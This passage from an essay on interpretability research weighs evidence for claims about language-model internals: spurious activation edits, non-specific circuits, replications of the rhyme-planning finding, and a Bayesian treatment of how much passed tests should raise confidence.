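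The most worrying results came from a method that automatically searches for a direction that changes the model's answer when edited. Liu and Chen ran the search on models with hidden pathways, using a task of choosing between "he" and "she", and it mostly found those pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect through the hidden pathway. The search accepts any pathway that changes the answer, including one that the model never uses itself.

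Liu and Chen had planted these routes, so the figures show that the error can happen but not how often it does. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of relying on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers kept the search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their check can miss routes where each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Still, these results suggest that the error is uncommon in some models, at least when the search is free to use the real mechanism.

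Checking that edited activations were close to normal ones failed as a safeguard. In the pronoun task, the edits that worked through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to normal than the edits that worked properly. It helped to force units later in the network back into their normal range and check whether the effect survived. Researchers who study games can avoid much of this difficulty by editing the game instead of the activations.

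### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a clean intervention may not single out one explanation. A network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it might check separately for "first without second" and "second without first". Both methods always give the same answers, so only the internal steps could distinguish them.

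*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether studying the internal steps settles such questions. According to the summary in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations that fit equally well, even for random networks. This problem may be better or worse in large models, but they often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so an account of one pathway can be correct but incomplete.

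In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a related problem in real language models. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the parts were whole attention heads and layer blocks, the circuits passed the usual checks. Much the same parts appeared for different examples of a task, and for most tasks, removing them hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size.

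Removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much harm as removing the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. A circuit labelled "addition" was often a set of parts that the model needs for nearly everything. The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. By comparison, one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

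Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from example to example. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for the same task. So it is often true that particular parts matter for addition, but explaining how the model adds takes more evidence.

Comparisons between models can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then asked whether two versions of a network used the same attention heads. The versions' top ten heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far less when the researchers broke ties at random, so much of the apparent similarity came from the tie-breaking rule.

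### The rhyming claim in other models

The claim about rhymes is a good test of the more optimistic view because it included a specific prediction that other researchers soon checked. At least three papers tested the claim on other models in the 14 months after Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method, whereas the kill-shot claim about Pong is still untested after nine years.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They note that the original evidence was a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. They used a much simpler edit than Anthropic's. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the average activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "-ight", subtracted the average for "-ing", and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one position.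 Gemma 2 9B had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The edit worked in nearly all the models, but that is not strong evidence of planning. In most of them it worked only at the last word of the first line, where it may simply have changed the model's representation of the sound to match. A model that looks back for the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line would also pass this test.

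A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the second line by itself, deleted its last word and had each model fill the gap. Without the first line, the text did not show that a rhyme was needed. All 23 models still produced a word with the right sound more often than chance, and edited lines led to the new rhyme at rates close to those for ordinary lines. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made the rhyme more likely, though perhaps only the last few did so, as "bathed in a golden" does for "light".

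Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion with the Qwen-3 models, using features similar to Anthropic's. They gave the models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The models contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made models write "an" less often. Multiplying them by five made models that had been failing at the task write "an" more often, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. This supports the claim that the models plan one word ahead.

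For couplets, the researchers edited features for the sound of the rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the rhyme did not seem to lead up to it, since the models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after their original words as after the words they wrote under the edit. This test may have missed some planning, because the edit pushed the models towards the new rhyme in both cases. Some couplets did contain features for a specific upcoming word, and these could shape a short phrase such as "in the night".

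The two results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Both support the claim that information about the rhyme is present early and affects the last word. Both are also consistent with a model that prepares only the last few words, and neither shows that the model composes the whole line around the rhyme. This narrows the claim for open models. The claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku still rests on Anthropic's own tests.

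*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that probes can identify the coming rhyme more accurately at the line break than at the first word after it. In the Gemma 3 models, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. This evidence is weaker because it comes only from probes.

None of these tests is a fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's work. Ameisen led the paper on circuit tracing, and Callum McDougall co-wrote both that paper and *What's the plan?*. But Maar and colleagues used a different method, so a flaw in circuit tracing is less likely to have produced the result.

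Other researchers have checked the tool itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary neurons instead of learned features and got similar results. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied circuit tracing to the way GPT-2 decides which of two numbers is greater, which another team had worked out in 2023. The tool found interesting structure partly automatically, but there were hints that it breaks the computation down differently from the 2023 analysis.

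### How far a passed test should move a reader

How much a successful test should raise confidence depends on how easily a false claim could have passed it. Write the probability that a claim is true as odds, so that 50% is 1 to 1 and 20% is 1 to 4. After the claim passes a test,

new odds = old odds × (share of true claims that pass ÷ share of false claims that pass).

Suppose that 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones pass a test. These figures are invented but reasonable for a decent test. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. A claim that starts at 50% rises to 75% after one pass and 90% after a second, independent one. A claim that starts at 20% rises to 43% and then 69%. A failure divides the odds by 7, because 10% of true claims fail and 70% of false ones do, so a claim that starts at 50% falls to 12.5%.

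The table shows what happens if the test becomes better or worse at rejecting false claims while still passing 90% of true ones:

| False claims that pass | From 50%, one test | From 50%, two tests | From 20%, one test | From 20%, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 69% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% | 90% | 43% | 69% |
| 80% | 53% | 56% | 22% | 24% |

One test that lets through 10% of false claims provides about as much evidence as two that each let through 30%. Two tests that each let through 80% provide very little. The strictness of the test can also matter as much as the starting rate of true claims. Raising that rate from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds that a claim that passes is true, and so does cutting the share of false claims that pass from 30% to 7.5%. A pessimist and an optimist about a field should therefore roughly agree after a few demanding tests, but they can disagree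 indefinitely if the tests are easy.

Several of the tests described above look easy in this sense. The usual score for feature descriptions barely separated large trained networks from random ones. Comparing a circuit with a random set of parts did not show that the same parts matter for other tasks. These scores don't translate directly into the percentages in the table, but passing any of these tests should change a reader's mind only slightly.

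### Choosing a starting rate

The record from games gives only a vague starting point for judging claims about current models. Outside checks of published claims suggest that about 56% survive, at least in a narrower form, with an interval from 24% to 84%. If a claim passed one test that true claims pass 90% of the time and false claims pass 30% of the time, that range would become 49% to 94%.

It is better to compare claims that have similar evidence. A feature label based on the feature's strongest examples is like an explanation based on a bright patch on a heat map, even if a language model chose the label. A claim that passed a test using a targeted edit to the model's internals is more like the claims about stored boards in Othello or plans in Sokoban. Claims about language models are still harder to check, because researchers can compare an Othello network's stored board with the real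 one but have no similar reference for how a language model represents a landmark or a rhyme.

The starting rate should depend most directly on the level of the claim. Claiming that a model wrote a line in order to reach a rhyme requires showing that the model represents the rhyme, that this representation affects the words, and that it does so by preparing for the ending. If each step has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a 51% chance of being right. The five tested claims about mechanisms in game-playing networks fit this pattern. Three had to be narrowed, though none turned out to be simply wrong.

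The other useful features of a claim concern its tests. These features belong in the starting rate only if the claim has already passed those tests, and counting them again afterwards would use the same evidence twice. An intervention deserves more weight if the network's activity stays normal all the way to the output, because the effect is then less likely to come from a pathway the model never uses.

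In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) think it is better to build interpretability in from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to pass much of its computation through named concepts. The training also taught the model to handle missing words, so removing a word to measure its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It avoids some of the problems with explaining a finished model, but outside researchers still need to test whether its named concepts do what their names suggest.

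A control with a random network helps measure the share of false claims that pass. If a method finds a "sentiment" mechanism in 30 out of 100 random networks, the 30% in the calculation is a measurement rather than a guess. That rate may still be too low for trained networks, which contain many real patterns that a researcher could mistake for the one in question. Li and Subramani's comparison with circuits for other tasks is therefore more demanding.

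Independent testers matter partly because researchers can choose which of their own tests to report. If a team tries three separate tests that each pass 30% of false claims, and publishes whichever one works, about 66% of false claims will get through, along with nearly all true ones. A published success then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only about 60%, rather than the 75% that a single test would give. An outside team that announces its test in advance avoids this problem.

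Repeating a test with the same method adds less evidence than it seems to, because it may repeat the same mistake. If 80% of the false claims that passed the first test also pass the second, passing both raises the probability that a claim is true only from 75% to 77%. A different method adds more, which is why the simple edits by Maar and colleagues are useful evidence about rhyming. For closed models, outsiders usually can't run either kind of check and have to rely on tests that the developer chose.
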